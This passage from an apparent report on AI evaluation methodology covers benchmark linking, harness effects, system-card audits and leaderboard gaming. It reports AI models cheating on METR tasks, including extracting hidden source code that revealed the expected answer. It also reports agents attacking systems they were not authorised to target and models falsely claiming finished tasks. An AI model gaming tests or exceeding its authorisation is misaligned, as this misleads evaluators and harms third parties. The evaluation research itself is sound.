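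Their findings mostly held for newer models, so the low agreement among safety benchmarks was not just a problem with older, weaker models. Capability benchmarks agreed with each other more than safety benchmarks did, by 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and by 0.38 for later ones.

### Reporting a gain at equal capability

Someone who claims to have made a model safer should report its capability score before and after the change, along with both safety scores. Readers can then see how much safety improved beyond what the change in capability would predict:

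gain at equal capability = change in safety score − b × change in capability score

Here b is the number of points by which the safety score typically rises for each extra point of capability, which researchers can estimate from a group of comparable models. In this invented example, b is 4 and the original model has a capability score of 1 and a safety score of 70:

| | New capability | New safety | Predicted safety | Gain at equal capability |
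| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger model | 3 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Same model with a new safety method | 0.5 | 76 | 68 | 8 |

The larger model has the better safety score, but nearly all of its improvement is what one would expect from its size. The safety method deserves more credit, but it made the model slightly less capable, which a developer would want to know before adopting the method.

The weakness of this calculation is that b will be too high if the stronger models in the comparison group also had more safety training. If capability alone added only 1 point of safety instead of 4, the larger model's gain would be 8 points. A better experiment is to train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, one with the safety method and one without. Their capability scores should then be nearly equal, so b hardly matters.

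Ren and colleagues warn that rules about holding the model constant have been weak in the past. Early researchers on image recognition proposed robustness measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, like the calibration measure without its accuracy term. Researchers should use such benchmarks where they exist, but for many properties nobody has found one.

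The two capability scores must come from the same benchmarks, weights and reference models, because adding a model to the table changes every model's score. The benchmarks must also be hard enough that stronger models have room to improve. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 100% on one of the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used and about 96% on another. A much stronger model could barely improve on those scores, so its capability gain would be underestimated and its safety gain overestimated.

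## Keeping scores comparable over time

A benchmark on which GPT-4o already scores 100% can't show whether next year's model is better. Scores can also stop being comparable because models have learned the answers, or because testers have changed the questions, the judge or the software. The score then changes, or stays the same, for reasons unrelated to how good or safe the models are.

### Tests that become too easy

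A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Its results become imprecise even before then. For example, the nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time needed by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't.

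Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR put the model's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model was better than earlier ones, but nobody could say by how much, or whether progress had sped up.

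The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same limit with its cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two new models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI had limited them to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI uses this cap to keep results comparable, and without it success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap lets AISI continue the series, but the series now measures what a model can do with a limited number of tokens, which may be much less than what an attacker could get from it.

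The other solution is to add harder tasks. METR did this in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and some are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they require more judgement than the old coding tasks, so a result that combines both kinds may not measure quite the same ability as before.

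### Leaked questions, corrections and new judges

Test questions that appear on the internet can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a benchmark's questions but has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It will get that quarter right, plus 40% of the rest:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55

If a benchmark's questions have leaked, a model might score 55% on them but only 40% on new questions of the same difficulty. Leaks can affect safety benchmarks similarly, since a model may learn to refuse the published prompts but still answer reworded versions.

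Correcting a benchmark can also change its scores. Fixing the faulty instructions for 52 of bAbI's 1,000 questions could raise a model's score by up to 5.2 percentage points without any change to the model.

A new judge can have a larger effect. In the earlier example of a model that gave 100 harmful replies to 10,000 prompts, the judges' false alarms pushed the reported failure rate up to 2.88%. A judge that caught as many harmful replies but raised half as many false alarms would lower the reported rate to 1.89%. The model would appear about a third safer, although its replies were the same.

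### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore to discover the goal. People can solve all of them.

The two scores came from different harnesses. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of reasoning effort:

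| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Runs with the Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

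ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable to measure, and ARC Prize has decided to publish both results with clear labels.

Many people compared the wrong scores anyway. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the right comparison was with 62.7%. The improvement from 62.7% to 99.9% is still very large. But OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about settings that kept the model's reasoning and condensed its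 history.

Harnesses affect scores on more ordinary tests too. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on a harness's instructions, tools and structure raised a model's success rate on cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If AISI had tested last year's model with the old harness and this year's with the new one, it would have credited those points to the new model.

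Several test conditions often change at once. When FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, came out, leading models solved less than 2% of it. OpenAI later reported 25% for its o3 model. In a call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy cited this as a sign of rapid progress, but noted that o3 had used far more computing power to answer the questions. OpenAI had also run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. o3 was probably much better than the earlier models, but the two scores alone can't show how much of the gain was due to the model.

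### When models cheat

A scoring rule can stop working even if nobody changes it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

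METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also tried the two alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

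The same choice of scoring rule would have made little difference for a model that rarely cheated. A chart that joins such a model to GPT-5.6 Sol with one line would therefore hide how much more GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends on the rule.

### Attackers who improve

Safety tests often stand in for human attackers, who learn over time, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't get harder after publication. If developers train a model to resist last year's jailbreaks while attackers invent better ones, a fixed test will show progress even if real attacks are succeeding more often.

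To tell these changes apart, testers can run both old and new attacks on both old and new models. In this invented example, each figure is the share of attacks that succeed:

| | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 model | 20% | 60% |
| 2026 model | 5% | 30% |

The 2026 model is more robust because it resists both sets of attacks better. But attackers in 2026 succeed against that year's model 30% of the time, whereas attackers in 2025 succeeded against theirs only 20% of the time. A benchmark that kept using the 2025 attacks would show the success rate falling from 20% to 5%. Comparing the two rows shows how much credit the developer deserves, and the bottom-right cell shows the present danger.

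### How to keep a series going

Most of the remedies are simple, although testers need to start using them before anything has gone wrong:

1. They keep a representative set of questions private and compare scores on it with scores on the public set. In the contamination example, the public score is 55% and the private score is 40%. Dividing the gap by the share of private questions the model gets wrong, 0.15 ÷ 0.60, recovers the quarter that it memorised.
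2. They give the benchmark a new version number whenever they change the questions, judge, harness or scoring rule, and publish the number with every score. Readers then know not to compare a score from version 1 with one from version 2.
3. They save every reply. If they later change the judge, the new judge can mark the old replies, and any difference in the scores must come from the judging.
4. They run some old models on the new version. If last year's model scores 70% on version 1 and 50% on version 2, readers can see that the new version is harder.
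5. They carry some questions over from one version to the next. These can connect the versions even if the old models are no longer available.

Running an old model on a new test can also provide a point of comparison. OpenAI built a test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If both models ran under the same conditions, this is strong evidence of improvement on that kind of failure. But OpenAI knew about the failure before it released Astra, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

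### Linking tests through shared questions

The last remedy needs some mathematics, because a raw score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the model. Item response theory, the method of exam analysis that Desai and colleagues used, separates the two. In its simplest form, it gives each test-taker an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

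This is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, two units above gives 88%, and one unit below gives 27%. If p is the share of equally difficult questions that a model gets right, rearranging the formula gives

a − d = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose a benchmark starts with a set of old questions, and its makers later add a set of harder ones. To keep the example simple, all questions within a set are equally difficult. Three models take the test at different times:

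| Model | Score on old questions | Score on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | Not tested | 73% |

Models A and C have no questions in common, but model B connects them:

1. The scale needs a starting point, so the makers set the difficulty of the old questions at 0. Model A gets half of them right, so its ability is also 0.
2. Model B gets 88% of the old questions right, so its ability is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.
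3. Model B gets half of the new questions right, so their difficulty must equal its ability, 2.
4. Model C gets 73% of the new questions right. It is therefore about one unit above their difficulty, and its ability is 3.

C is three units ahead of A on the common scale, a larger gap than their raw scores of 73% and 50% suggest. The formula predicts that C would get 95% on the old questions and that A would get only 12% on the new ones.

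The calculation goes wrong if the shared questions have leaked. Suppose model B scored 88% on the old questions because it had memorised some of the answers, and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its true ability would be 1, the new questions would have a difficulty of 1, and model C's ability would be 2. Although the leak affected only model B, it would also inflate the estimates for model C and every later model linked in this way. Testers should check the shared questions one by one and drop any that have become much easier than the others.

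The formula also shows why saturation is damaging. If a model answers 25 out of 50 questions correctly, getting one more right raises its estimated ability by 0.08. If it answers 48 correctly, one more raises the estimate by 0.71. If it answers all 50 correctly, the estimate is infinite.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses linking on a large scale. Its Capabilities Index is built on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. They treat each benchmark somewhat like a single exam question, but use the percentage score instead of a pass or fail:

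expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s × (D − C)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope s is large if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model solve many more of them. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 88% for GPT-5 (capability 2.65) and 23% for GPT-4 (capability 1.60). With a slope of 1, it predicts 66% and 40%.

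Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because a model can link benchmarks only if it has scores on several. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the known scores. They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's public index uses the same approach but rescales the numbers.

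This makes it possible to compare models released years apart, even if no single benchmark could distinguish among both the weak models and the strong ones. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimates also agree well with an independent measure, METR's time horizons, explaining about 85% of the variation in their logarithm.

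The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do so completely. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. But for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which is good for such a simple statistical model.

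The method can't repair bad data. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses, so the capability estimates include some harness effects. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also make the same questions count about twice as much.

Speed-ups in progress are particularly hard to detect. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data in which progress was steady, and it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In November 2026, METR used Epoch's index in a study of progress at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Even with a constant scale, researchers still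 have to choose which models to include, and adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Could safety have an index?

Anyone could put safety scores into the same equation, but the resulting number would be hard to interpret. Scores on different safety benchmarks correlate only weakly, and those for refusal and over-refusal correlate negatively. A single index would have to favour one of the two or give very different models similar middling scores.

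The index would also depend heavily on which benchmarks people had built. With twenty tests of refusal and two of deception, it would mostly measure refusal. Many safety scores rise with capability, so capability might be the main thing they have in common. An index built on a single shared dimension could then end up measuring capability instead of safety.

It would be more sensible to have several scales, each for one narrow property, such as needless refusal or false claims of having finished a task. Their makers would need results for individual questions, a check that each question belongs on its scale, and shared questions whose difficulty stays the same. Constant difficulty is hard to ensure in safety, because developers may train against known prompts and newer models may recognise more of the tests. For rare failures, there may be no usable scores to link, because all of the ability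 estimates are infinite if every model passes every question.

So a safety counterpart looks feasible for common, well-defined failures, and much less so for safety as a whole.

### Alignment scores in system cards

Some developers repeat safety tests from one model to the next and publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. One of the longest-running examples is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which first appeared in the Claude 4 system card in 2025. Anthropic says an AI agent based on Claude holds thousands of long simulated conversations with the model under test, in unusual invented situations. Claude summarises the results, and people also review them.

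The cards do not show steady improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour was about as rare overall in Claude Opus 4.6 as in Opus 4.5, though some types of it became more common. Claude Mythos Preview then improved on nearly every safety measure, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of its card. In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

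Both the model and the audit's setup can affect these results. A newer investigator may be better at provoking bad behaviour, and a newer judge may be stricter. Anthropic checked part of this for Mythos Preview by using two different models as the investigator, and the trends were consistent. Comparing scores within one card is still much safer than comparing them across cards, provided that all the models in the card took the same version of the audit.

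The audit may also be close to saturation. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour, 1.05 for cooperation with misuse and 1.03 for compliance with deception. A perfect successor could improve the last score by only 0.03. An average so close to 1 can also hide serious failures. For example, a score of 1.05 could mean that one conversation in 180 was as bad as possible and the rest were perfect. Harder situations would make the audit more informative, but Anthropic would then need to rerun it on older models to keep the scores comparable.

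A real improvement in the score may not mean less risk. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If failures become half as common but each does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by 50%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls the model's alignment risk very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

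Whether a chart shows progress also depends on which measure it plots. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but stated slightly more false claims as fact. Both can happen if a model says "I don't know" less often. For example, out of 100 questions, an older model might answer 60 correctly and 10 wrongly and decline 30, while a newer one answers 70 correctly and 12 wrongly and declines 18.

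Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each chooses its own tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares five of Anthropic's system cards with one another and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, not the models themselves. Running the same audit on all the models would be a fairer way to compare them. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it used its auditing agent on several OpenAI models.

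### The time needed to defeat safeguards

AISI has instead tried measuring how long an expert needs to get past a system's safeguards. In one heavily defended area of misuse, this took about 40 times as long for one leading system as for another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

AISI tested two different systems, once each, and a different attack worked on each. The comparison shows that much stronger safeguards were possible and that at least one developer had put them into use, but not that safeguards in general had become 40 times better. AISI also reports that progress was much more limited for some other systems and for other kinds of misuse, and that it got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

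More capable models don't explain the change either. Using data from a public attack contest, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them.

Measuring how long experts take to break a system's safeguards has an advantage over using a fixed list of attacks, because the experts can use whatever they have learned since the last test. If they have become more skilled and still need longer, the safeguards have probably improved by more than the increase in time indicates. But the result also depends on luck and on who the experts are, since one person may quickly find a weakness that another misses for days. Comparisons over time would be more reliable if several experts attacked each new system and the same people attacked an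 older one again with their current methods.

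## How scores become rankings, and how rankings are gamed

Someone choosing between two models usually has several scores for each. One model may resist more jailbreaks while the other answers more harmless questions. To rank them, whoever runs the leaderboard must choose a rule for combining the scores, and two reasonable rules can produce different rankings.

### Averages, ranks and win rates

The simplest rule is a weighted average. Suppose system A refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while system B refuses 85% and answers 80%:

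| Weights (harmful to harmless) | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One to one | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Three to one | 86.25 | 83.75 |

System A scores 10 points higher than system B on harmful requests and 20 points lower on harmless ones. B ranks first if the two scores are weighted equally, the systems tie if harmful requests count twice as much, and A ranks first if they count three times as much.

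No experiment can find the right weights. If 1% of requests are harmful, then out of 10,000 requests A gives 10 fewer harmful answers than B and 1,980 more needless refusals. With weights of two to one, one harmful answer counts as much as 198 needless refusals, and with equal weights it counts as much as 99. Whether either figure is reasonable depends on the harm, so a safety ranking of these two systems always contains a value judgement, even if its makers never thought about it. AILuminate's grades, for example, give no weight to answering harmless requests.

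Averages also need scores in the same units. A leaderboard that mixes percentages with hours can instead rank the systems on each test and average the ranks. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average score | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 90 | 50 | 76.7 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
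| B | 89 | 89 | 80 | 86.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 55 | 58.3 | – | 3.67 |

B has a much better average score than A. But if only A and B enter, A has the better average rank, because it wins two tests by a single point and ranks don't reflect the size of a win. If C and D also enter, B overtakes A in average rank, although neither system's scores have changed, because both newcomers beat A on test 3 and push it down to fourth place. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that do well on a rival's weakest test.

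A system's win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats, averaged over the tests. If there are no ties, win rates always produce the same order as average ranks, so they have the same weakness.

Benchmark makers can avoid choosing weights by publishing every score separately. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in late 2026. The tracker gives separate results on 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that different models lead on different tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often on ordinary tasks, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted instructions that attackers had hidden in its reading material. Those attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

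Sometimes a full profile of scores shows which model is better without any weights. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Gemini 4 Neon (0.8% against 8.0%), and fewer jailbreaks about chemical weapons worked on it (1.4% against 5.7%), so it is the better choice for anyone who cares only about those two risks. When neither model leads on everything, a hospital and a software company can each apply their own weights. The drawback is that every developer can advertise whichever test its model wins.

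### Ratings from pairwise votes

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that began in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Raw win rates would be unfair here, because some models face weaker opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a rating R and assumes that

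chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of an exam question. The 10 and the 400 only set the scale. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be about 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

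The Arena first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. They rely on the same formula for the expected result but change after every contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If K is 20, a win over an equal opponent earns 10 points, and a win over an opponent rated 400 points higher earns about 18. Updating ratings after each game works well for chess players, who get better or worse over time. An unchanged AI model has a fixed strength, but its Elo rating still depends partly on the order of its contests. Bradley–Terry uses all the results at once, so the order makes no difference.

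*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Bradley–Terry works only if the results are a fair sample of each model's performance, a chain of contests connects every pair of models, and preferences are consistent. If voters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can describe those preferences.

Votes are a poor guide to safety. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that vote-based leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how it performs in long tasks with real consequences. And someone who asks for dangerous instructions will probably vote for the model that supplies them.

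### The AI Safety Index

Other rankings rely on expert graders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

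1. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, benchmark scores, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.
2. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard and gave each indicator as much weight as they thought it deserved.
3. The institute converted the letters to numbers, such as 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B, and averaged the experts' grades within each domain.
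4. It then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | C− | F |
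| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The institute evidently rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02. If five experts graded a domain and one of them raised one grade from C+ to B−, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.013. Two such changes would have kept OpenAI at C+, so its fall to C means very little.

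Anthropic's first place hardly depends on the weights, because it has or shares the highest letter grade in every domain. The weights matter more further down the ranking. xAI has better grades than Z.ai for risk assessment and safety frameworks but a much worse grade for current harms, so someone who cared mainly about companies' preparations would rank xAI higher.

The Index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from a secretive one, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It therefore uses indicators on which it can find meaningful differences between companies. This makes the comparison more workable but leaves out matters such as spending on protecting model weights from theft.

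Two of the indicators are also questionable as measures of safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably reject that policy.

Letting the experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent than fixed weights would, which the institute also accepts. But fixed weights would replace the seven experts' value judgements with the institute's.

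The overall grade can also hide a serious complaint. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the experts criticised top-ranked Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know how the company's system was used. The full Index includes the criticism, but military use is only one of nine indicators in the current harms domain, where Anthropic still has the best grade.

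eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. A hospital could use them to decide which companies to question closely, but it would still need to test the product it wanted to buy.

### Ranking companies is not ranking research

A funder can't use the Index to decide which research results deserve credit. Only two of its 37 indicators are about research: whether a company publishes work on extreme risks, and whether it supports outside researchers. A company can improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy, without any new research results. A university group that invents an important safeguard does not appear in the Index, and if all nine companies adopt the safeguard, their order may stay the same.

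Similarly, a ranking of models can't show which method deserves the credit, because each model's score reflects its size, its data and many training methods, often including methods that other people invented.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A leaderboard gives developers a reason to seek a higher rank as well as a better model. One easy way to raise a rank is to submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

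Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If Φ(t) is the chance that one error is below t standard errors, the chance that all 27 errors are below t is Φ(t)²⁷. The highest error is equally likely to be above or below the value of t for which

Φ(t)²⁷ = 0.5

This gives Φ(t) = 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975, so t is about 1.95. The average highest error is slightly larger, at 2.0. The published score will therefore be about two standard errors too high, even though the 27 versions are equally good.

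This could greatly distort the result of a safety test. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. The best of 27 such tests would typically show a failure rate of about 1.1%, so the model would look almost twice as safe as it is.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues chose the case of 27 versions because in early 2025 they found Meta testing that many private models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta tested 43. Google tested 10. Developers could keep the results private and publish only the score of the model they released. Singh and colleagues examined two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena, as they disclose in the paper.

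They also tried the tactic by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In both cases, a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can still use this noise to publish a higher score if it can discard the lower one.

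The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with different strengths. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated models differ. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 models after 3,000 votes inflates the score by only about 11 points.

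A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points from luck. That gain shrinks as the released model collects new votes. After another 9,000, the original 3,000 make up a quarter of the total, and the gain falls to between 3 and 4 points.

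Real versions differ, however, and a developer that tests 27 of them can pick the one that Arena voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena thinks this is good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain on the Arena itself.

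Access to Arena data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena objects that the paper puts open models at 8.8%, and says the real figure is 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding them to the models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%.

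The paper also found that 205 of the 243 models had, without any announcement, nearly or completely stopped appearing in contests, compared with 47 that the Arena officially listed as retired. If enough models disappear, the chains of contests that connect the rest can break.

Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena says it lets any provider test as many versions as it has room for. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. Waiting for new votes deals with luck fairly well, but it does not tell readers how the other versions scored, and LMArena did not agree to publish those results.

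### Overfitting a hidden test

A developer can also learn about a hidden test from the scores it receives. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long known this, so many, including Netflix, have based the final ranking on answers that the public leaderboard doesn't use. This protects the final result, but the public scores can still become badly misleading.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The hidden test consists of yes/no questions, and the attacker:

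1. submits many sets of completely random answers;
2. keeps the sets that the leaderboard says are at least half right;
3. answers each question by a majority vote of those sets.

Each set the attacker keeps matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt tried this with 4,000 questions on the public leaderboard and 8,000 in reserve. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions would reduce the public error from 50% to about 39%. The error on the reserved questions stays at 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about them.

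Honest competitors can do the same thing less efficiently, just by keeping every change that raises their score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is to show a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best error so far is 20% and the margin is one percentage point. If the team's next entry has an error of 19.5%, the leaderboard still shows 20%. If the one after that has an error of 18.7%, the leaderboard rounds it to the nearest point and shows 19%. The displayed error can fall only about 100 times, so even a million submissions would reveal little about the hidden answers.

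With k submissions and n hidden questions, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is very likely to grow no faster than

(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary figure by 10. With 4,000 questions, it raises the Ladder's by only about 11%.

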